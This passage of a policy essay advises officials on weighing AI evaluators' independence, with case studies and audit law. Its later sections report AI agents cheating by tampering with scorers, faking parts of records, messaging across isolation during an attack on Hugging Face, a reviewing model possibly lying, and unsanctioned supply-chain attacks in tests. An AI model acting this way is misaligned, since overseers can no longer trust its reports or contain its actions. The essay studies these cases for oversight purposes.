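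As law firms describe it, the test concerns financial interests and contingent fees. It doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer or how many years the auditor can work for that developer, so a firm could earn most of its revenue from auditing one company, year after year, and still count as independent. This definition is weaker than the one in the European rules for online platforms.

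The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. This makes the audit fairly objective but gives cautious companies a harder standard to meet. Suppose one company promises a month of safety testing and does three weeks, while another promises one week and does it. Only the first has broken its promise, although it tested its model for three times as long. The audits are therefore a poor basis for ranking companies by safety.

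The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to make it public. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the public version as a redacted copy with a summary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a "high-level summary". The difference matters because a summary written by the company may leave out the auditor's reservations, as HireVue's announcement did.

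The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first penalty is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. A company might find the penalty cheaper than delaying a major release. The publicity from a failed or missing audit would probably worry the company more than the penalty.

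Other states have concentrated on approving evaluators instead of making companies hire them. Kalkar and colleagues call such approved evaluators independent verification organizations and list these measures, all from 2026 except Ohio's:

| Measure | What it does | Does a company have to use an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets a state agency approve verifiers that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | No |
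| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Lets the state approve up to five verifiers for a pilot | No, but passing can help a company in court |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether verifiers would be useful | No |
| Ohio HB 628 (a bill from December 2025) | Would license verifiers that are independent of the AI industry | No |

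State approval can keep out unqualified or heavily conflicted evaluators, but a company can still choose the most lenient approved evaluator, or use none. The Ohio bill has the broadest test of independence, since it refers to independence from the whole industry. It would also let the state cancel a verifier's license if the verifier lost its independence or used outdated methods. But each verifier would choose which risks to assess, so a company could look for one that ignored its model's worst weaknesses.

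Respondents to Virginia's study rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. Expertise is no use without access, even if it is the most important condition. The study, which Kalkar and colleagues quote, warned that a verifier who sees only what the developer shows would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Illinois gives auditors a right to necessary materials, which is a good reason to prefer its approach to a license alone.

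### Bills before Congress

Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would license verifiers and make assessments mandatory. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, under which licensed verifiers would audit frontier models twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue most of the licenses. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require an assessment every six months, by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department.

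Licensing would give power over verifiers to the Commerce Department, which has its own stake in the results. A verifier that depended on the department for its license might hesitate to criticize a company the administration favored.

The June draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits unless they engaged in willful misconduct. A small nonprofit could then publish a harsh finding without fearing that a company would sue it into bankruptcy, but the law would also protect a careless verifier that approved a dangerous model. Weak penalties made inflated ratings more profitable for the rating agencies. A better law would protect honest criticism and still let people sue over gross negligence.

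Congress has not passed either proposal, and newer ones would give the government a more direct role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which couldn't dismiss them. This would answer the main objection to METR's work inside Anthropic, but political leaders might still influence the evaluators.

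### New York City's audit law in practice

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first American law to require audits of commercial algorithms. It bars employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

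The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

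The city's definition of independence is stricter than Illinois's in some respects. An auditor can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit. The auditor also can't have direct financial interests or significant indirect ones. Applied to frontier AI, the first rule would probably stop Irregular from auditing any model it had helped train.

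Even so, few employers published audits. In a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent). This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because some employers don't use such tools. The law also covers only tools that largely determine a decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so an employer can decide that a person made the final choice and publish nothing.

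Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a poor result could also stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it, and the public would never see the audit. The published reports are therefore a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are in general.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for another 2024 study and found wide disagreement about auditors' role and what made an auditor legitimate. Auditors also had trouble getting data from employers and vendors. A definition that excludes people with conflicts of interest leaves open what the remaining auditors should do and how they will get the records they need.

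Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller reviewed the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied largely on complaints and received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, operators misdirected 75 percent of the calls. Complaints would be a poor way to enforce such a law even if the hotline worked, since applicants often can't tell whether software rejected them.

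Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its law applies above fixed thresholds, one for revenue and another of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations for training a model, and a company can't easily dispute whether it meets them. Large developers must also register with the state from 2027, a year before the audits begin, so officials will have a list of companies that must be audited and can notice a missing audit without waiting for a complaint. The EU's exception for similar models is closer to New York's approach, because it lets a company make the first decision about whether it needs an outside evaluator.

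## How should a policymaker weigh a particular report?

Even where a law requires an independent auditor, an official still has to decide how much of the auditor's report to believe. The cases of HireVue, FrontierMath, Irregular and METR suggest eleven questions to ask, six about the author's ties and five about the work. An official can answer many of them from public documents and ask the author the rest, taking note of any refusal to answer.

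### Questions about ties

| Question | A good answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the author's income comes from parties with a stake in the result? | A percentage for each party, including free computing and model access; ideally no more than 10 to 15 percent from any one of them | Donor lists, annual accounts, tax filings |
| Who chose the evaluator? | A regulator, a random draw or a funder with no stake | The report's account of its terms; the company under test |
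| Do pay or future access depend on the result? | A fixed fee or none, and a period of access agreed before testing | The contract |
| Who could edit the report or block it? | The author has the last word, the company can remove only listed kinds of secrets, and the report marks each removal | The contract; the report's redaction statement |
| Do the people who reached the conclusions own shares in the company, or have they recently worked there or sought a job there? | No, or they stepped aside from the decisions their tie affects | Conflict statements, staff biographies, board lists |
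| What policies has the author already argued for? | A public list of positions | Testimony, open letters, lobbying registers |

Few specialists in AI could meet the 10 to 15 percent limit today, so a higher share is mainly a reason to examine the other answers more closely. American nonprofits' public tax filings show total income but usually omit donors' names. An official should treat the influence of undisclosed funding as unknown rather than assume it is harmless.

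An official who can ask only one of these questions should ask who could block publication, because readers can allow for visible bias in a report but can't allow for a report that was never published. Some companies now publish their terms for evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) has sections on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Outsiders can also examine an arrangement before it produces any reports. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), for example, Aswad asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

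Good answers about people's ties are specific. Paul Christiano, a senior adviser at the American testing center, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The foundation announced that he would step aside at the center from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The ban on all evaluations is sensible, because someone who helps oversee one company could also gain from a harsh finding about its rival. Some of the tie remains, since the center's other staff will test the models of a company their colleague helps oversee.

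### Questions about the work

| Question | A good answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What does the report claim, and what did the author leave out? | A claim that bears on the decision at hand, with a list of exclusions | Summary, scope and limitations |
| Could someone else repeat the work? | The model version, settings, scoring rules and margins of error are public, even if the test questions are secret | Methods section, published code and data |
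| Did the author fix the questions and the pass mark in advance? | A dated plan from before the testing began | A public registry or the evaluator's website |
| Has anyone else found the same thing? | Yes, with different funding and a different method | Other evaluators' reports, system cards |
| Has the author published findings against its own interest? | Yes, on matters important to its funders, clients or cause | Past reports |

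OpenAI says in its guide to third-party evaluations that the most useful reports specify which claim the test was designed to support. This is good advice, because readers easily assume a result shows more than it does. A model that fails to break into ten simulated networks in a week might still break into a real one in a month.

Another common mistake is to treat a small difference between scores as meaningful when it falls within the margin of error. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions, its score would probably fall between 74 and 89 percent, so a model that scored 87 percent isn't clearly better. An official shouldn't choose between two models based on close scores reported without margins of error.

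Evaluators seldom repeat each other's tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold about half the time. 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. A score that nobody has repeated therefore calls for caution, even if its author has no conflicts of interest.

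A record of findings that go against an author's own interests is good evidence of independence because it is hard to fake. Companies welcome some criticism, however, such as reports of a gap in their monitoring, and that criticism is weaker evidence. The lack of findings against interest means less for a new organization with three reports than for one with fifty.

### How much to discount a conflicted report

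A conflict of interest doesn't show that a finding is wrong. Epoch AI, for example, was working for OpenAI and still published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had advertised. The conflict matters most for the parts of a report that readers have to take on trust, and hardly matters for tests that anyone can repeat.

For the rest, the right discount depends on how often the author would reach the same verdict if it were false. Suppose an official has 200 models to consider, of which 100 are safe and 100 are dangerous. Before reading anything, the official should give any one of them a 50 percent chance of being safe. A careful evaluator and a lenient one then test them all, with these invented results:

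| | Careful evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe models it calls safe | 90 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Dangerous models it calls safe | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Chance that a model it calls safe is safe | 82% | 62% |
| Chance that a model it calls dangerous is dangerous | 89% | 93% |

The careful evaluator calls 110 models safe and is right about 90 of them, or 82 percent. The lenient one calls 157 safe and is right about 97, or 62 percent. The lenient evaluator's approval is still evidence, but it raises the official's confidence by 12 percentage points, compared with 32 for the careful evaluator's. If a ministry had to be at least 75 percent sure a model was safe before buying it, the lenient evaluator's approval wouldn't be enough.

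The lenient evaluator's warnings, however, are slightly more reliable than the careful evaluator's. The lenient evaluator calls only 43 models dangerous, and 40 of them (93 percent) are. An official who ignored everything from conflicted evaluators would discard some of the strongest evidence available.

The general rule uses odds, which compare the chance that a model is safe with the chance that it is dangerous:

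*odds after the verdict* = *odds before* × (*chance of this verdict if the model is safe* ÷ *chance of this verdict if it is dangerous*)

The odds start at 1 to 1. Approval from the careful evaluator multiplies them by 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5, and approval from the lenient one by 97 ÷ 60, or about 1.6.

Nobody knows the real error rates of AI evaluators, but an official can check a decision against several plausible rates. If the official would make the same decision whether an evaluator wrongly passes 20 percent or 60 percent of dangerous models, the evaluator's conflict of interest doesn't matter for that decision. Otherwise, the official has a good reason to pay for a second test.

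### Which way an author is likely to lean

Some authors may lean toward alarm instead. Suppose an evaluator calls 97 of the 100 dangerous models dangerous, but also 60 of the 100 safe ones. A warning from this evaluator would raise the chance that a model is dangerous only from 50 to 62 percent, while a reassurance would raise the chance that it is safe from 50 to 93 percent. The official therefore has to work out which conclusion the author would have preferred.

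An evaluator paid by the AI company it assesses is probably biased toward reassuring findings. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on AI companies for business may produce favorable assessments to keep it. The studies of credit ratings and drug trials support this concern.

A group funded to reduce the risk of a catastrophe may tend to overstate that risk, since its donors might lose interest if the risk seemed small. The evidence for this bias is weaker than for the bias in bond ratings, because researchers haven't measured it in the AI field. The group may also need companies' cooperation, which gives it a reason to soften its findings.

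An industry group has reason to favor rules that cost its members little, so it may exaggerate the expense of a strict rule or play down the harm a weak one would allow. If such a group still concluded that its members could easily afford yearly audits, officials should take that very seriously.

### When five reports are not five pieces of evidence

If five careful evaluators each called a model safe, and their mistakes were unrelated, the odds that it was safe would be 4.5 to the fifth power, or about 1,845 to 1. The official could be more than 99.9 percent sure that the model was safe.

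But suppose all five evaluators use the same test, and it can't detect what is wrong with 10 of the 100 dangerous models, so those 10 always pass. The evaluators' other mistakes are unrelated, so almost no other dangerous model passes all five evaluations. Each evaluator wrongly fails one safe model in ten, so about 59 of the 100 safe models pass all five. A model with five clean reports is then safe in 59 cases out of 69, or 86 percent. With one clean report the figure was 82 percent, so the other four add very little.

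A shared funder can have a similar effect on judgments about which risks deserve attention, because the funder may have chosen five groups that all overlook the same alternative.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly the same evidence can spread across several reports. METR worked from messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI's own report drew partly on METR's investigation. A United Nations scientific panel then made the attack the subject of its first thematic brief, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses it to argue for stronger rules. An official could cite all four organizations, but much of what the public knows about the agents' behavior comes from OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's timeline of the intrusion is a better second source because Hugging Face had separate records.

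The documents can share an interpretation as well as data. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the attack mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions rather than a failure of corporate oversight. The panel's independence is also disputed. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that it has close ties to donors who helped finance the AI companies it assessed. The reported ties are another reason not to count the brief as separate confirmation, though they don't make it wrong.

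### METR's report on the Hugging Face attack

METR took no fee for its investigation, but it needed OpenAI to agree to the scope, OpenAI could redact the report, and METR worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. These pressures all favor a mild report, so the findings that embarrass OpenAI deserve the most trust. For example, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that agents had faked parts of the record in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

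METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it enough data. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that sent them. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board.

METR's more comforting interpretations need more caution. For example, it concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, to read the long transcripts. It warns that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing and may have made them look better than they were. METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied. It also couldn't question the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

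The parties agreed on seven questions before the work began, which limited METR's freedom to choose convenient ones later. OpenAI asked for the one about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehavior. It is a fair question, but a yes would shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

An official can rely on the report as a description of the attack. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so the report offers almost no evidence about whether the company's systems are safe now, and OpenAI's critics and defenders would both be wrong to cite it on that question.

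### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, compares models on 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. That benchmark uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

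Several of the ranked companies are Gray Swan's clients. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its security platform, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a contest that Gray Swan announced in October 2026.

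| Developer | Known tie to Gray Swan | Share of runs in which its agents cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Client; a Gray Swan co-founder chairs its safety committee | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra (the best score) |
| Anthropic | Client; sponsors prizes | 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2; 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gray Swan helps test its models; sponsors prizes | 8.0% to 19.5% for Gemini 4 models; 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (the worst score) |
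| Nvidia | Partner on 12 more benchmarks | Among the higher rates |
| xAI | No client relationship on public record | 50.9% for Grok 4.7 |
| Moonshot, Z.ai | None on public record | Among the higher rates |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. The tie to OpenAI goes beyond business, because Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings. OpenAI disclosed Kolter's role at Gray Swan when it announced the board appointment, but Kolter still helps lead the firm that publishes the ranking while overseeing the company at the top of it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave up his Gray Swan shares in 2024, so that older tie matters less.

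However, the results don't look like favors to clients. Google is effectively a client, and one of its models came last. On a different benchmark, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that an Nvidia model did worst. Attackers had a 94.3 percent chance of hijacking it within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan was announcing its partnership with Nvidia at the time. Both findings go against the evaluator's commercial interests, although the Gemini model that came last belongs to an older series than Gemini 4.

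Familiarity is a more likely source of bias. According to Link, developers of the most advanced models already use Gray Swan's benchmarks in their own safety testing, so clients have had more opportunity to fix what Gray Swan looks for. Their agents may cheat less in general, or may only have learned to avoid Gray Swan's traps. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, but an official should ask whether any client has seen them, or very similar ones.

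Gray Swan also sells protection against attacks on AI systems, so it benefits when unprotected models look weak. The tracker's December 2 update notes mention results for a version of Nvidia's model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan therefore appears to be scoring one of its own products alongside other companies' models, which accountants would call a self-review threat.

According to InternetUA, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results. Faisal adds that the company has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A policymaker reading that policy should above all check whether Kolter can influence how Gray Swan tests OpenAI's models. Kolter is directly involved in Gray Swan's public work, having promoted the tracker in an interview with TechCrunch.

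The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 percent, the range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Small gaps near the top of the ranking therefore mean little, but chance can't explain the difference between 4 and 60 percent.

The leaders did worse in other tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the British institute's capability evaluations. In its hacking tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, with a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unsanctioned activity from that model than from earlier OpenAI models. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's, because the models and tasks were different, but they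 do mean that a low rate of cheating on office tasks may not carry over to hacking.

A ministry that wants to buy AI agents could reasonably use the tracker to rule out the worst models. It should then try the rest on its own tasks, since the tracker is weak evidence for preferring OpenAI to Anthropic.

### A think tank paper on incident reporting

GovAI is a research institute that studies how to govern advanced AI. It has received grants from Coefficient Giving, and some of its researchers helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which called for outside audits. GovAI is therefore unlikely to conclude that existing rules are good enough. Its paper on incident reporting argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report serious incidents or that independent investigators examine them.

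It helps to separate the facts in a paper like this from the judgments. GovAI writes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. It also writes that EU rules don't require an outside investigation after an incident. An official's lawyer could check both statements in an afternoon, so GovAI's funding and opinions should have little effect on whether a policymaker accepts them.

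GovAI also points out that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers, and takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting rules. The conclusion is plausible, but the argument has a weak point because regulators can know about an incident before the public does. GovAI says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, for example. To judge the size of these gaps, an official would need to know how many incidents companies had reported in confidence.

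Whether governments should require outside investigations is a judgment about costs and benefits, where the author's convictions matter most. The best check is to read someone with the opposite leaning, such as a scholar at the Mercatus Center. If both accept the same facts about California and EU law, the official can focus on their disagreements, such as whether compulsory investigations would make companies less willing to look for problems.

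### Choosing who should build a test

Officials sometimes have to commission a test instead of judging a finished report. Thurnherr and colleagues offer nine criteria for deciding who should develop it. They describe four options: a government institute builds the test alone, builds it with hired experts, pays others to build it, or leaves it to AI companies. An official first identifies who is capable of the job, then selects the most suitable among them.

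Independence is only one criterion in this scheme. Others include specialist skill, security clearance, access to models, cost and urgency. If harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to whoever can do it fastest. They would give government a bigger role when preventing the harm is especially important and private developers have other incentives.

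Accepting a less independent evaluator makes sense when commissioning a test, because a perfectly independent test is little use if it arrives after the model's release. But a good reason for hiring an evaluator with a conflict of interest doesn't make its results more reliable. An official who chose a company's contractor because time was short should discount a favorable result as much as if there had been no deadline.

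Thurnherr and colleagues also note that it can be hard to separate developing a test from running it and interpreting the results. A different organization may do each job, so an official should ask about ties at every stage. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, and METR later helped interpret what the agents had done.

### Can evaluators game the questions?

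Any fixed list of questions invites evasion. A company can send money through a charitable fund so it doesn't appear in an evaluator's accounts. An honest answer can also mislead, as when METR's checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment while an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. Reuel and colleagues add that checklists are burdensome and that evaluators haven't widely adopted this kind of documentation.

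Officials can make evasion harder by asking for documents, such as the contract and the dated test plan, instead of a yes or no. They should also not combine the answers into a single score, because an evaluator could do well on ten of the eleven questions and still have signed a contract that lets the company suppress the report. Even an imperfect list of questions has some value, because a false written answer gives a government grounds to stop using the evaluator.

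### Do strict tests favor rich or unaccountable organizations?

Strict tests of independence favor large organizations. A $200,000 contract is 40 percent of the income of a nonprofit with a $500,000 budget, but only 0.002 percent of the revenue of a consultancy that earns $10 billion. Small groups also have fewer staff to document their finances and fewer donors whose support would let them refuse company money.

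A rigid test could also favor organizations that answer to almost nobody. An evaluator funded by one billionaire with no AI investments would pass every check for company money, but only the billionaire could replace its leaders if its work were careless. Officials should ask who can correct or dismiss an evaluator, as well as who pays it.

These are good reasons not to use the questions to screen out evaluators. A small evaluator that depends on one client can still produce a valuable report if it publishes its methods and others can repeat the test. Governments could also help small evaluators meet stricter standards by funding them for several years at a time.

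Officials can also misuse these questions by asking them only of people they disagree with. A ministry that wants AI investment might examine the donors of every group that warns about a model, yet accept a reassuring report from the developer's own contractor without similar scrutiny. Critics would then face a milder version of OpenAI's subpoenas, and the ministry would miss the conflict of interest most likely to mislead it.
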